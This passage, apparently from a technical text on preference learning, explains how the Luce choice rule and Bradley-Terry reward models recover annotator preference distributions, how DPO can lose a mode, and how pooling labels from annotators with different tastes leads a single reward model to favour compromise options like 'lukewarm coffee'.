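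Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, compared the two kinds of label. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to score 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and paired the responses into 300,000 comparisons. When they drew labels from the Luce choice rule, the simulated annotator picked the lower-scoring response, and so differed from the fixed label, in 33.6% of comparisons.

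This made little difference to their main result. With both kinds of label, the highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation with fixed labels and 95.1% with sampled ones. They suggest that the noise takes more comparisons to average out. However, this noise is the kind the training loss assumes, and they list a test with human preferences as future work.

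### Simulated personas

Some researchers base their simulated annotators on real people. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) chose 200 "digital twins", each built from one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each person's answers and had it estimate, for 43,834 pairs of chatbot responses, the probability that the person would prefer one response to the other. They fitted a scoring function to each twin's probabilities and treated these functions as the true preferences. To make the training data, they drew twins and pairs at random and used the Luce choice rule to produce the labels. Their method for mixed populations did better on this data than standard training.

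The personas differ in realistic ways, and the researchers who created the twins found that language models could predict held-out survey answers with about 88% accuracy. This result is some evidence about survey answers but none about choices between chatbot responses. Because the rule generates the labels, every persona's labels follow it, whether or not the real person's choices would.

### Testing a method on its own assumption

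If a researcher draws labels from the Luce choice rule and then fits a Bradley-Terry model to them, the model's assumption about the annotator is true by construction. This can test whether there are enough labels, whether the network is flexible enough and whether tuning goes too far, but not whether the method works on people, because none of the simulated annotators behaves in a way that the model rules out. None of them has circular preferences like Tversky's participants, breaks ties by length or finds two similar answers easier to compare than two different ones.

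Gao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their setup measures the mismatch between a small reward model and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. They add that the results might not carry over to people because reward models resemble one another. If the gold model and the small model have the same flaw, the experiment will not detect it.

Drawing labels from several different rules, as Lee and colleagues did, is a harder test. Their error types are still guesses about people, and they note that real behaviour may not match any single one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley-Terry model a "local approximation to a complex feedback process". Measuring how good the approximation is for a given group of annotators requires data on their own choices.

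### Sampling with people

The rule also lets us recover a distribution from choices. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), Sanborn and Griffiths used real choices to draw samples from a distribution in someone's head.

"Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People" adapts a standard computer method for sampling from a distribution when only the ratios of its densities are known. The program repeatedly proposes a random change to the current option, then accepts or rejects it with some probability. One valid acceptance probability, Barker's, is p(new) / (p(new) + p(current)), where p is the density. This is the Luce choice rule, so a person who follows the rule can perform the accept-or-reject step by choosing between the two options.

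To see why this works, suppose the program is at A with probability p(A), and that it proposes B from A as often as it proposes A from B, with probability q. The probability of being at A and moving to B is then

$$p(A)\, q\, \frac{p(B)}{p(A)+p(B)} = p(B)\, q\, \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)}$$

The right-hand side is the probability of being at B and moving to A. Moves between any two options are equally frequent in each direction, so the distribution stays the same. After enough steps, the program visits each option in proportion to its weight. For the coffee drinker from before, if the program is equally likely to propose either of the other cups, it would spend 59% of its time at hot, 39% at iced and 2% at lukewarm.

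Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on categories rather than preferences. They taught people to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by their height. The heights of the farmed fish followed a bell curve with one of two averages and one of two spreads, and the ocean fish could be any height within a range. Participants then saw pairs of fish and picked the one they thought came from the farm. One fish in each pair was the program's current state and the other was its proposal, so neither actually came from the farm. Each person's choices produced three chains with different starting points, and the researchers discarded roughly the first 20 steps of each and kept the remaining 60.

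The heights recovered from people's choices matched the bell curves they had learned, with averages close to the true ones and a wider spread for people who had learned a wider curve. This supports the rule as an approximation, although the analysis covers only 40 of the 50 participants. The researchers excluded eight because their chains never crossed, a sign that the chains had not converged.

The spreads were somewhat too wide. Sanborn and Griffiths suggest that people may have misjudged the heights slightly or chosen less decisively than the plain rule predicts. Less decisive choices correspond to a temperature λ above 1, at which the program samples from p raised to the power 1/λ. This widens the peaks without moving the modes.

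Farmed fish have a single most typical height, so the experiment did not test a distribution with two peaks, which is harder to sample. If the program can only propose small changes in temperature, it must pass through lukewarm coffee to get from iced to hot, and our drinker would pick lukewarm over iced less than 5% of the time. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) describes the general trade-off, in which small steps take a long time to find the modes and large steps make it hard to locate a mode precisely.

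The researchers also extended the method so that people could judge by any criterion, such as how pleasant a chord sounds, and compared pairwise choices with a slider. Participants picked colours to match eight words, including "lavender" and "sunset", and other people rated the results. The colours chosen with the slider matched the words better. Many of those from pairwise choices matched badly, even after the researchers tried other step sizes and wordings of the question. A pairwise choice carries at most one bit of information, so recovering a person's distribution this way takes many choices.

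### The reward is the log of the distribution

Sanborn and Griffiths's method required a person to respond at every step, but Dumoulin and colleagues proved that a reward model can recover the same distribution from a fixed set of labels.

Their theorem assumes that the annotator follows the Luce choice rule with weights p*(x), and that every pair of options has some chance of appearing in the data. The expected reward-model loss is then lowest when

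$$r(x) = \log p^*(x) + C$$

for some constant C. Equivalently, the exponential of the reward is proportional to the implicit preference distribution.

The proof is short. For a given pair, let P* be the annotator's choice probabilities and P_r the ones that the reward model predicts. The expected loss on that pair splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(A,B) = H(P^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^* \,\|\, P_r\big)$$

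The first part, the entropy of the annotator's choices, does not depend on the reward. The second is never negative and equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Setting r = log p* makes them agree on every pair at once, so any other reward with the lowest possible loss must make them agree on every pair too:

$$\sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \sigma\big(\log p^*(A) - \log p^*(B)\big)$$

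The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so the two gaps are equal. Moving the terms for A to one side gives

$$r(A) - \log p^*(A) = r(B) - \log p^*(B)$$

The left side depends only on A and the right side only on B. Since the equation holds for every pair, both sides must equal one constant, C.

For the coffee drinker, the optimal rewards are 1.79 for hot, 1.39 for iced and −1.61 for lukewarm, or those three numbers all shifted by the same amount. Taking exponentials and scaling them to add up to one gives back 59%, 39% and 2%.

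The condition on pairs matters for distributions with several modes. If an annotator compares hot coffees only with each other and iced coffees only with each other, the labels determine the shape of each peak but not their relative heights, because the proof yields a separate constant for each group. A few comparisons between the groups are enough to link them. The same problem arises in language-model training, where annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that adding a different constant for each prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a reward of 2 for a poem and 1 for a proof written for another prompt doesn't mean that annotators liked the poem more.

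The labels also do not determine the annotator's temperature. If someone with distribution p* chooses at temperature λ, the exponential of the optimal reward is proportional to p* raised to the power 1/λ. A decisive person with mild tastes can therefore give the same labels as a hesitant person with strong tastes.

The theorem describes the minimum of the loss with unlimited data and a network that can represent any reward. For finite data, Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the reward gaps a neural network learns approach the true ones as the number of labels grows. Their bound is much weaker for pairs in which one option nearly always wins. Predicting 50.5% when the truth is 50% puts the gap off by only 0.02, but predicting 99.5% when the truth is 99% puts it off by 0.70. The depth of a valley between two favourites is therefore harder to learn than the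 relative height of the peaks, unless the data include options partway down the slope.

### Recovering two peaks

Dumoulin and colleagues tried this out on a distribution with two peaks, which they later reused with two simulated annotators. The options are numbers between −10 and 10, and the distribution combines two bell curves:

$$p^*(x) = \tfrac{2}{5}\, N(x;\, -2.5,\, 0.25) + \tfrac{3}{5}\, N(x;\, 2.5,\, 1.0)$$

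The second number in each bracket is the centre of the curve and the third is its standard deviation. Both curves are cut off at −10 and 10, which makes almost no difference.

The researchers drew 32,768 (2^15) pairs uniformly from the whole range and labelled them with the Luce choice rule. They trained a small network with four hidden layers on the labels, took the exponential of its output and scaled the result to a total area of one. The curve closely followed the original distribution, with both peaks and the valley between them in the right place.

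The weights 2/5 and 3/5 are the areas under the two peaks, but the rule depends on the peaks' heights. The peak at −2.5 has the smaller area, but it is a quarter as wide as the other and therefore 2.7 times as tall. This annotator picks −2.5 over 2.5 about 73% of the time, although samples from the same distribution would land near 2.5 more often.

So a single score for each option can represent two favourites with something worse in between. The Bradley-Terry model allows the reward to have more than one peak, provided the labels come from an annotator who has two favourites.

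The experiment's 32,768 comparisons cover its single dimension densely. In an experiment with sentences, Dumoulin and colleagues used the same number of comparisons for a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and sentences of up to 50 tokens, which allows around 10^224 sequences. The labels still steered the model effectively. The researchers suggest that natural language may occupy only a small part of this space and that the pretrained model already covers that part well, or that steering a model doesn't require recovering the whole distribution.

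### Long sentences and a wider family of rules

The difference between height and area causes a stranger problem with text. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the probability of a sentence is the product of these, so every additional token makes it smaller. If each token has probability 0.1, a sentence of 10 tokens has probability 10^−10 and one of 40 tokens has 10^−40. A model can still produce mostly long sentences, because there are many more of them.

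Dumoulin and colleagues used such a model as the implicit preference distribution of a simulated annotator. They trained it only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and it hardly ever generates short ones. Yet under the plain rule, the annotator preferred sentences of up to 20 tokens to sentences of 30 or more about 97% of the time.

They considered this unrealistic, since nobody prefers a short sentence merely because fewer short sentences exist. Human feedback data tend to show a slight preference for longer responses. Their remedy is to divide the log-probability of each sentence by its length |x|, which gives the average per token:

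$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p^*(A)}{|A|} - \frac{\log p^*(B)}{|B|}\right)$$

Suppose a 15-token sentence has an average log-probability of −5 per token, perhaps because the model assigns a low probability to its ending so soon, and a 40-token sentence averages −3.5. The totals are −75 and −140, so an annotator using the plain rule picks the short sentence almost every time. If the rule uses averages instead, the long sentence scores 1.5 higher, and the annotator picks the short one only 18% of the time.

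The table gives the measured probabilities of preferring a short sentence to a long one for annotators built from three models.

| Sentences used to train the model | Plain rule | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 tokens | 100% | 100% |
| Fewer than 50 tokens | 99% | 36% |
| 30 to 50 tokens | 97% | 5% |

Under the plain rule, all three annotators prefer shorter sentences to nearly the same degree, regardless of what their models learned to write. After division by length, their choices match the kinds of sentences their models produce.

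Both versions belong to a family that Dumoulin and colleagues call preference behavior distribution equations. In this family, the annotator's choices depend on the gap in a quantity Ω, which is computed from the distribution:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\Omega(A) - \Omega(B)\big), \qquad \Omega(x) = f(x)\log p^*(x) + g(x), \qquad f(x) > 0$$

The plain Luce choice rule has f = 1 and g = 0, and the length-corrected version has f = 1/|x| and g = 0. Every member of the family is a Bradley-Terry model with Ω as the score, but the members differ in how Ω relates to the distribution.

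A second theorem covers the whole family. If the annotator and the model in training use the same f and g, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution π equals p*. By the earlier argument, the two values of Ω can differ only by a constant C. The terms in g cancel, which leaves

$$p^*(x) = \pi(x)\, e^{C/f(x)}$$

If C were positive, p* would be larger than π everywhere, and if C were negative, it would be smaller everywhere. Neither is possible because p* and π each add up to one, so C is zero and the distributions are identical.

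The labels determine Ω up to a constant, but many combinations of f, g and p* lead to the same Ω. The researcher therefore has to choose f and g, and the distribution recovered from the labels depends partly on that choice.

### How DPO can lose a mode

DPO scores a response by β log(π/π_ref), so it also belongs to the family, with f = β and g = −β log π_ref. If the annotator instead follows the plain Luce choice rule, the model's equation for preferences differs from the annotator's, and training leads to a distribution other than p*.

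The argument from the first theorem shows where. At the minimum, DPO's score must equal the log of the implicit preference distribution plus a constant:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} = \log p^*(x) + C$$

Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

$$\pi(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\; p^*(x)^{1/\beta}$$

The tuned model is the reference model multiplied by a sharpened or flattened version of the annotator's distribution. Reinforcement learning on the optimal reward with the same penalty has the same solution. Dumoulin and colleagues tuned a model on labels from the two-peaked distribution at β = 1, 4 and 16, and the results matched the formula each time.

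At β = 1 and with a uniform reference model, which gives every option the same probability, DPO returns p* itself. Values above 1 flatten the distribution, and values below 1 sharpen it. Suppose there are two modes with weights 0.4 and 0.6, a uniform reference and β = 0.1. The exponent is 10, so the ratio between the modes becomes

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{10} = 1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$$

The annotator preferred the larger mode in only 60% of comparisons, but that mode ends up with about 98% of the probability and the smaller one with 2%. The smaller mode nearly disappears when the developer turns the reward gap into a language model. The gap of 0.41 is correct, and the annotator followed the rule exactly and could have supplied unlimited labels.

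With continuous options, the surviving mode may not be the one that started with more probability. In the distribution with peaks at −2.5 and 2.5, the peak at −2.5 starts with 40% of the probability, but applying the same exponent raises its share to more than 99.9% because it is the taller peak.

The reference model can also change which mode gets most of the probability. If it produces the smaller mode 100 times as often as the larger one, the smaller mode keeps 63% of the probability at β = 0.1, even though the annotator mildly prefers the larger one.

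Whether the outcome counts as an error depends on what annotators judge when they choose. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that annotators might judge how much a response improves on what the reference model would typically produce. In that case their choices could follow DPO's equation, and by the second theorem DPO would recover their distribution exactly. A 60% preference at β = 0.1 would then come from an annotator whose distribution is split 98 to 2. The labels are the same under both assumptions, so they can't show which is right.

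For a developer who takes the plain rule at face value and wants to keep both modes, the same family of equations offers an alternative. Setting f = 1/α and g = (1 − 1/α) log π_ref in the model's equation changes the solution to

$$\pi(x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1-\alpha}\; p^*(x)^{\alpha}$$

With α between 0 and 1, this is a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions. The exponent on p* never exceeds 1, so training can't exaggerate the annotator's preferences. With a uniform reference, modes with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.45 and 0.55 at α = 0.5 and don't change at α = 1.

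## One annotator with two tastes compared with two annotators with one taste each

A reward model can learn two peaks from one annotator who has two favourites. It learns something quite different from two annotators with one favourite each, even when their distributions average to the same two-peaked curve.

### Two ways to mix distributions

Annotator i's implicit preference distribution gives option A the density p_i(A), and annotator i provides a share w_i of the labels. The shares add up to one.

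A density mixture is one annotator whose single implicit preference distribution is the weighted average of several distributions. An annotator mixture is a population in which each label comes from one randomly drawn annotator, who has a distribution of his or her own. If everyone follows the Luce choice rule, the probability that a label favours A over B is

$$\underbrace{\frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(A)}{\sum_i w_i\, p_i(A) + \sum_i w_i\, p_i(B)}}_{\text{density mixture}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\sum_i w_i\, \frac{p_i(A)}{p_i(A)+p_i(B)}}_{\text{annotator mixture}}$$

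The density mixture averages the distributions and then takes the ratio, while the annotator mixture takes each annotator's ratio and then averages the ratios. Dumoulin and colleagues compared the two formulas using the same distributions and shares.

Labels pooled from a crowd follow the annotator mixture. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a population's preference on a pair as the probability p of choosing A, averaged over annotators. If each label comes from a newly drawn annotator, the share of m labels that favor A is an unbiased estimate of p with variance p(1 − p)/m, whether each person wavers or always gives the same answer. At an even split, 100 labels give a standard error of 5 percentage points. *MiCRo* (2025) also uses the annotator mixture, in the form of a mixture of Bradley-Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt.

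### Why the two formulas differ

Let m_i be the total density that annotator i gives to the two options, and P_i the probability that this annotator picks A:

$$m_i = p_i(A) + p_i(B), \qquad P_i = \frac{p_i(A)}{m_i}$$

Since p_i(A) equals m_i P_i, the density mixture can be rewritten as

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i\, P_i}{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}$$

Both formulas therefore average the same individual choice probabilities. The annotator mixture weights each one by w_i, and the density mixture by w_i × m_i.

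Someone who likes neither option much has a small m_i and so has little effect on the density mixture. In the annotator mixture, that person gets a full vote, and their preference can be very strong. Suppose a lover of hot coffee gives lukewarm a density of 0.19 and cold 0.01. The two add up to only a fifth of the distribution, but their ratio is 19 to 1, so this person picks lukewarm over cold 95% of the time.

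Subtracting the annotator mixture from the density mixture gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, P)}{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}$$

where the covariance runs across annotators, weighted by their shares. The density mixture favours A more strongly if the people who care most about the pair also tend to prefer A. With two annotators, the covariance is w₁w₂(m₁ − m₂)(P₁ − P₂), so the formulas agree only if the annotators give the pair the same total density or choose A with the same probability. With three or more annotators, they also agree if m and P happen to be uncorrelated.

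In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023), half of a population loves dogs and the other half loves cats. The population splits evenly between "dog" and "cat", and a single person who likes both equally picks each half the time. Adding "feline" as a third option distinguishes the two cases, as the second bus did for the commuter. Half the population still picks "dog", but the single person does so only a third of the time.

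### Three cups of coffee

Suppose a café serves coffee cold, lukewarm or hot, and two annotators each provide half the labels.

| | Cold | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |

The average has two peaks with lukewarm in the valley. A single person with this distribution picks cold over lukewarm with probability

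$$\frac{0.405}{0.405+0.19} \approx 0.68$$

The two separate annotators produce a different result. Annotator 1 picks cold over lukewarm with probability 0.80/0.99, or 81%. Annotator 2 does so with probability 0.01/0.20, or 5%. The average is

$$\tfrac12(0.808) + \tfrac12(0.050) \approx 0.43$$

so lukewarm beats cold in 57% of the labels. The density mixture uses the same 81% and 5%, but annotator 1's m is 0.99 and annotator 2's is 0.20, so annotator 1 gets 83% of the say.

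By symmetry, hot does as well against lukewarm as cold does. Between cold and hot, both annotators have an m of 0.81, and both formulas give an even split.

| Choice | One person who likes both | Two people who like one each |
|---|---|---|
| Cold over lukewarm | 68% | 43% |
| Hot over lukewarm | 68% | 43% |
| Cold over hot | 50% | 50% |

We can fit a Bradley-Terry model to the labels in the last column. The odds of cold against lukewarm are 0.43/0.57, or about 0.75, and the odds of hot against lukewarm are the same. If lukewarm has weight 1, cold and hot each have weight 0.75. These weights also predict the even split between cold and hot, so the model fits all three pairs exactly. Scaled to add up to one, the weights for cold, lukewarm and hot are about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, with a single peak at lukewarm, the temperature that neither annotator prefers.

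Tuning can make this much worse. Lukewarm's score is only 0.29 above the other two, but with β = 0.1 and a reference model that serves all three equally often, the tuned model serves lukewarm 90% of the time. It would serve lukewarm about 0.03% of the time if it were trained on the density mixture's labels with the same settings.

If a developer tested the reward model on new labels from the same two people, its predicted probabilities would be correct for every pair. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the model of the annotators is right. More labels would not help, because they would only confirm the same percentages.

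The fit is exact here because the annotators are mirror images and label equally often. If annotator 1 provides 70% of the labels, cold beats lukewarm 58% of the time and lukewarm beats hot 72% of the time. Multiplying the odds, as the rule requires, gives cold a 78% chance against hot, but the actual figure is 70%, so no set of weights fits all three pairs. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that some mixtures of Bradley-Terry annotators have no exact single-model equivalent. *MiCRo* states more broadly that a single reward function underfits a diverse population. For a developer, a poor fit can therefore be a sign of mixed tastes, but it can have other causes, such as the cycles that Tversky found in individual people's preferences.

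### Choosing from the whole menu

If the annotators chose from all three cups at once, both formulas would give the same answer. Each annotator's densities over the full menu add up to one, so every m_i is one and each annotator counts equally. The two annotators together would pick cold 40.5% of the time, lukewarm 19% and hot 40.5%, the same as the single annotator who likes both cold and hot.

Lukewarm is therefore this population's least popular choice when all three cups are available, but it beats either of the others in a pair. The odds of cold against lukewarm are 2.1 to 1 with all three cups available and 0.75 to 1 in the pair. Because the odds depend on whether the third cup is available, the population violates the choice axiom and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, although each annotator satisfies both. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) describes this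 effect in mixtures of people who each follow the Luce choice rule.

The density mixture also depends on information that pairwise labels don't contain. Choices determine only the ratios between one person's weights, so we need a convention to put two people's weights on the same scale. The density mixture makes each person's distribution add up to one, so the scale depends on which options we include. Suppose the café adds tea, which annotator 1 likes as much as all the coffees together and annotator 2 never drinks. Annotator 1's densities for coffee are then halved, and in the density mixture cold beats lukewarm only 59% of the time instead of 68%. The annotator mixture stays at 43%, because neither annotator's choices between coffees have changed.

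### When the middle option wins

Lukewarm doesn't always win. Suppose the annotators are mirror images in equal numbers, and each gives density a to the favourite, b to lukewarm and c to the least favourite. In the annotator mixture, lukewarm beats both of the others if

$$\frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{c}{b+c} < 1, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad b > \sqrt{ac}$$

In the density mixture, lukewarm beats them only if b is larger than the ordinary average of a and c, (a + c)/2. In the annotator mixture, b only has to exceed the geometric mean of a and c, which is smaller. In our example, the average is 0.405 and the geometric mean is 0.09. Lukewarm's 0.19 lies between them, so it comes first in the annotator mixture and last in the density mixture.

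Lukewarm wins in the annotator mixture if each person's score for it is above the midpoint between that person's highest and lowest scores. The result therefore depends heavily on how people choose between two options they don't want. If annotator 2 gave cold and lukewarm 0.10 each, and annotator 1 did the same with lukewarm and hot, each would pick at random between the two cups they like less. Cold would then beat lukewarm 69% of the time in the pooled labels. The annotators would still disagree about cold and hot, but their disagreement would no longer make lukewarm the winner.

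The condition always holds for bell curves, because the logarithm of a bell curve falls faster the farther it is from the peak. Someone who likes hot coffee, for example, minds the step from lukewarm to cold more than the step from hot to lukewarm. When two bell curves of equal width have peaks four standard deviations apart, the point halfway between them beats each peak in 56% of the labels from an equal annotator mixture, but in only 21% of those from the density mixture. In the annotator mixture, the halfway point ties with the peaks if the logarithm falls in a straight line on either side of the peak, and loses to them if the logarithm flattens out with distance.

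### The same problem in group beliefs

Philosophers know this problem from a different setting. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues recount Luce's observation that his choice axiom makes a person's choices from different menus behave like conditional probabilities. For example, the chance of picking cold from a menu of cold and lukewarm equals the chance of picking cold from the full menu, given that the pick is cold or lukewarm.

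In *Imaging all the People*, Hannes Leitgeb considers a group whose members hold different probabilities and receive a piece of evidence. The group can average the probabilities and then update the average, or each member can update first and the group can then average the results. Under the standard Bayesian rule, the two orders give different results except in trivial cases, such as when everyone started with the same probabilities. Leitgeb calls this a dilemma for the group, because the reasons for either order seem equally good. Averaging first corresponds to the density mixture, and updating first corresponds to the annotator mixture.

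Leitgeb's solution relies on a 1982 theorem by Peter Gärdenfors, which identifies the update methods for which the order makes no difference. These methods, known as general imaging, move each possibility's probability to others in proportions that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. For example, all of it might go to the most similar possibility that the evidence leaves open.

With imaging, taking hot coffee off the menu would move its density to the nearest temperature, lukewarm. Annotator 1 would then pick cold over lukewarm 80% of the time and annotator 2 only 1% of the time, for an average of 40.5%. The single person with the averaged distribution would also pick cold 40.5% of the time, so the two mixtures now agree. But someone who enjoys cold coffee and dislikes lukewarm would choose lukewarm more often than not, so imaging describes that person's taste poorly. The Luce choice rule avoids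 this by scaling up the densities that remain, but the order of the two steps matters because the scaling factor, 1/m_i, differs from person to person.

### Annotator misspecification

Dumoulin and colleagues use the term annotator misspecification for an unwanted mismatch between how annotators produce labels and how the trained model assumes they do. In the café, each annotator follows the Luce choice rule exactly, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to one annotator's labels alone would recover that annotator's distribution. The mismatch arises only when the developer pools the labels and fits them as if they came from one person.

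Pooled labels can look inconsistent because nobody recorded who gave them. Suppose a developer asks a group to judge which of two texts is more fluent. If both are equally fluent, some people may prefer the shorter text and others the longer one. The labels then contradict each other, although every annotator is consistent.

Methods other than reward modelling can make the same assumption. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* presents a method that estimates one underlying density from the distribution of the winning options, also under the Bradley-Terry model. If the two coffee drinkers compare each pair equally often, lukewarm makes up 38% of the winners and cold and hot 31% each, so such a method would also start from data in which lukewarm wins most often.

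### Coffee on a continuous scale

Dumoulin and colleagues used the two bell curves they had already combined into one annotator to demonstrate the problem. Annotator 1, who likes iced coffee, has the narrow curve centred at −2.5, and annotator 2, who likes hot coffee, has the wider one centred at 2.5. For each comparison, a program picked annotator 1 with probability 2/5 or annotator 2 with probability 3/5, gave that annotator two cups at random temperatures, and recorded the choice but not who made it.

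They then trained a model that assumes a single annotator who follows the Luce choice rule. This time the learned distribution missed the regions where either annotator's density was high, instead of recovering both peaks. In their words, the model learned "to serve lukewarm coffee to both annotators despite neither of them enjoying it".

The formulas show how much the labels differ between the two cases. The table gives the choice probabilities for the two peaks and the point halfway between them.

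| Choice | Density mixture | Annotator mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 over −2.5 | 2% | 60% |
| 0 over 2.5 | 4% | 43% |
| 2.5 over −2.5 | 27% | 60% |

A single person who likes both iced and hot coffee almost never picks the cup at 0. In the annotator mixture, the same cup beats annotator 1's favourite 60% of the time, because annotator 2 provides 60% of the labels and nearly always prefers the warmer of the two cups.

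The two mixtures also favour different points. In the density mixture, −2.5 beats 2.5 because annotator 1's taller peak gives that annotator a large m. In the annotator mixture, the height of a curve has no such effect, and 2.5 wins because annotator 2 labels more often.

The compromise is uneven, since the cup at 0 loses to annotator 2's favourite. A cup at 1.5 beats both favourites, with 60% of the labels against −2.5 and 63% against 2.5. Annotator 2 likes this cup fairly well, with a density about 61% of the peak's, but annotator 1 would never choose it over any cooler cup between the two peaks.

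Dumoulin and colleagues also plotted the choice probability for every pair of temperatures. In the annotator mixture, the plot has large regions where the probability is close to 50%, because the annotators have strong but opposite preferences. A model with a single score can predict this only by giving the two cups similar scores, so it represents a firm disagreement as one person being nearly indifferent.

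Unlike the three-cup example, this mixture has no exact Bradley-Terry equivalent. The cup at 0 beats the cup at −2.5 with odds of 1.5 to 1, and the cup at 2.5 beats the cup at 0 with odds of 1.35 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry these odds multiply, which would give the cup at 2.5 a 67% chance of beating the cup at −2.5, but in the mixture the chance is 60%. An error of this size would be easy to miss in a dataset with only a few labels per pair.

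### Short and long sentences

In the second experiment, Dumoulin and colleagues reused the three small language models they had trained on sentences of different lengths from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a standard collection of English text. The short-sentence model (up to 20 tokens) and the long-sentence model (30 to 50 tokens) served as annotators. The third model, trained on all lengths under 50 tokens, generated the pairs of sentences, and they tuned this model.

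A program labelled these pairs in two ways, both using the length-corrected Luce choice rule. For the annotator mixture, it chose the short-sentence or the long-sentence model at random for each pair and drew the label from that model's preferences. For the density mixture, it averaged the probabilities the two models gave each sentence and used this single distribution to draw every label.

The averaged distribution represents an annotator who likes short and long sentences but not those in between. The average of two probabilities is at least half the larger one, so its natural logarithm is at most 0.69 below that of the larger one. For a 15-token sentence, the difference is less than 0.05 per token. This annotator's score for each sentence is therefore almost exactly the higher of the two models' scores.

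The model tuned on the density mixture learned to write both short and long sentences, and its distribution of lengths had two peaks. The model tuned on the annotator mixture wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either of the models used as annotators. Dumoulin and colleagues consider this the same failure as with the coffee, since the model was tuned as if there were one annotator when there were two.

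But the preferences they measured suggest that the mechanism may be slightly different. The table shows how often each annotator preferred one length to another, with medium meaning 21 to 29 tokens. The last column is the average of the other two, so it gives the share of pooled labels.

| Choice | Likes short | Likes long | Pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 95% | 25% | 60% |
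| Medium over long | 98% | 16% | 57% |
| Short over long | 100% | 5% | 53% |

Medium sentences aren't the favourite in the pooled labels here, since they lose to short ones and only narrowly beat long ones. Part of the result probably comes from the starting model, whose training data included medium-length sentences. The pooled labels are so evenly split that they do little to discourage these sentences, but the density mixture clearly penalizes them. Opposing preferences largely cancel out in both experiments. With the coffee they also create a new favourite, while with the sentences they may mostly leave the model unchanged.

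### More than two groups

Both experiments have two annotators with clearly separated tastes. Shirali and colleagues describe a case with three equally large groups who judge summaries of different lengths. The first group scores long summaries 4, medium 1 and short 0. The second scores short summaries 4, medium 1 and long 0. The third mildly prefers medium summaries, scoring them 1 and the others 0.

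Under the Luce choice rule, medium summaries beat long ones in 50.3% of the pooled labels, and beat short ones equally often. A single person with the average of the three distributions would pick medium over long only 36% of the time. Medium therefore comes first in the annotator mixture and last in the density mixture, even though a third of the population favours it. Its lead in the annotator mixture is tiny, so at β = 0.1, with a reference model that produces all three lengths equally often, a tuned model would write medium summaries only 1.14 times as often as short or long ones.

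Shirali and colleagues also ran a simulation with three groups, whose favourites were ten steps apart on a circle of 40 possible responses. DPO favoured responses near the middle group's favourite, although the groups' average score was highest near the outer two groups' favourites. In such a population, DPO gives the top rank to the response with the best Borda count, which is its average probability of being preferred to the alternatives.

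Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in survey answers. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated each answer's score among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, then used the Luce choice rule to calculate how often each answer would be chosen over each of the others. When all four answers were equally likely to appear in a comparison, the third had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third.

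All of these studies simulate the pairwise choices with the Luce choice rule or its length-corrected version, rather than collecting them from people. The language models in Dumoulin and colleagues' experiment were small, but Shirali and colleagues have since tuned Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on labels from three simulated groups with different preferences about length. Larger models still learn from the same pooled labels, so a larger size alone can't help them distinguish one person with two tastes from two people with one each. Recording who gave each label can help, and so can a model that allows for several annotators. Using such a model, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had given which label, but the same approach failed with the sentences.

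## What a single score learns from a mixed population

In the three-cup example, one Bradley-Terry model fitted the pooled labels of two annotators exactly. For most mixed populations, no Bradley-Terry model fits exactly, but training still gives every response a score. The meaning of those scores then depends on how training weighs errors on different pairs of responses against each other.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

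Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the choice probabilities in the data. Let P(A ≻ B) be the share of pooled labels that favour A over B, and n(A, B) the share of all comparisons that involve this pair. With unlimited data, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_{\{A,B\}} n(A,B)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P(A \succ B)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(s(A)-s(B)\big)\Big)$$

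As with a single annotator, the loss splits into a part that doesn't depend on the scores and a part that measures the model's errors. Each pair's error is weighted by how often annotators compare that pair. For a mixed population, usually no set of scores makes every error zero.

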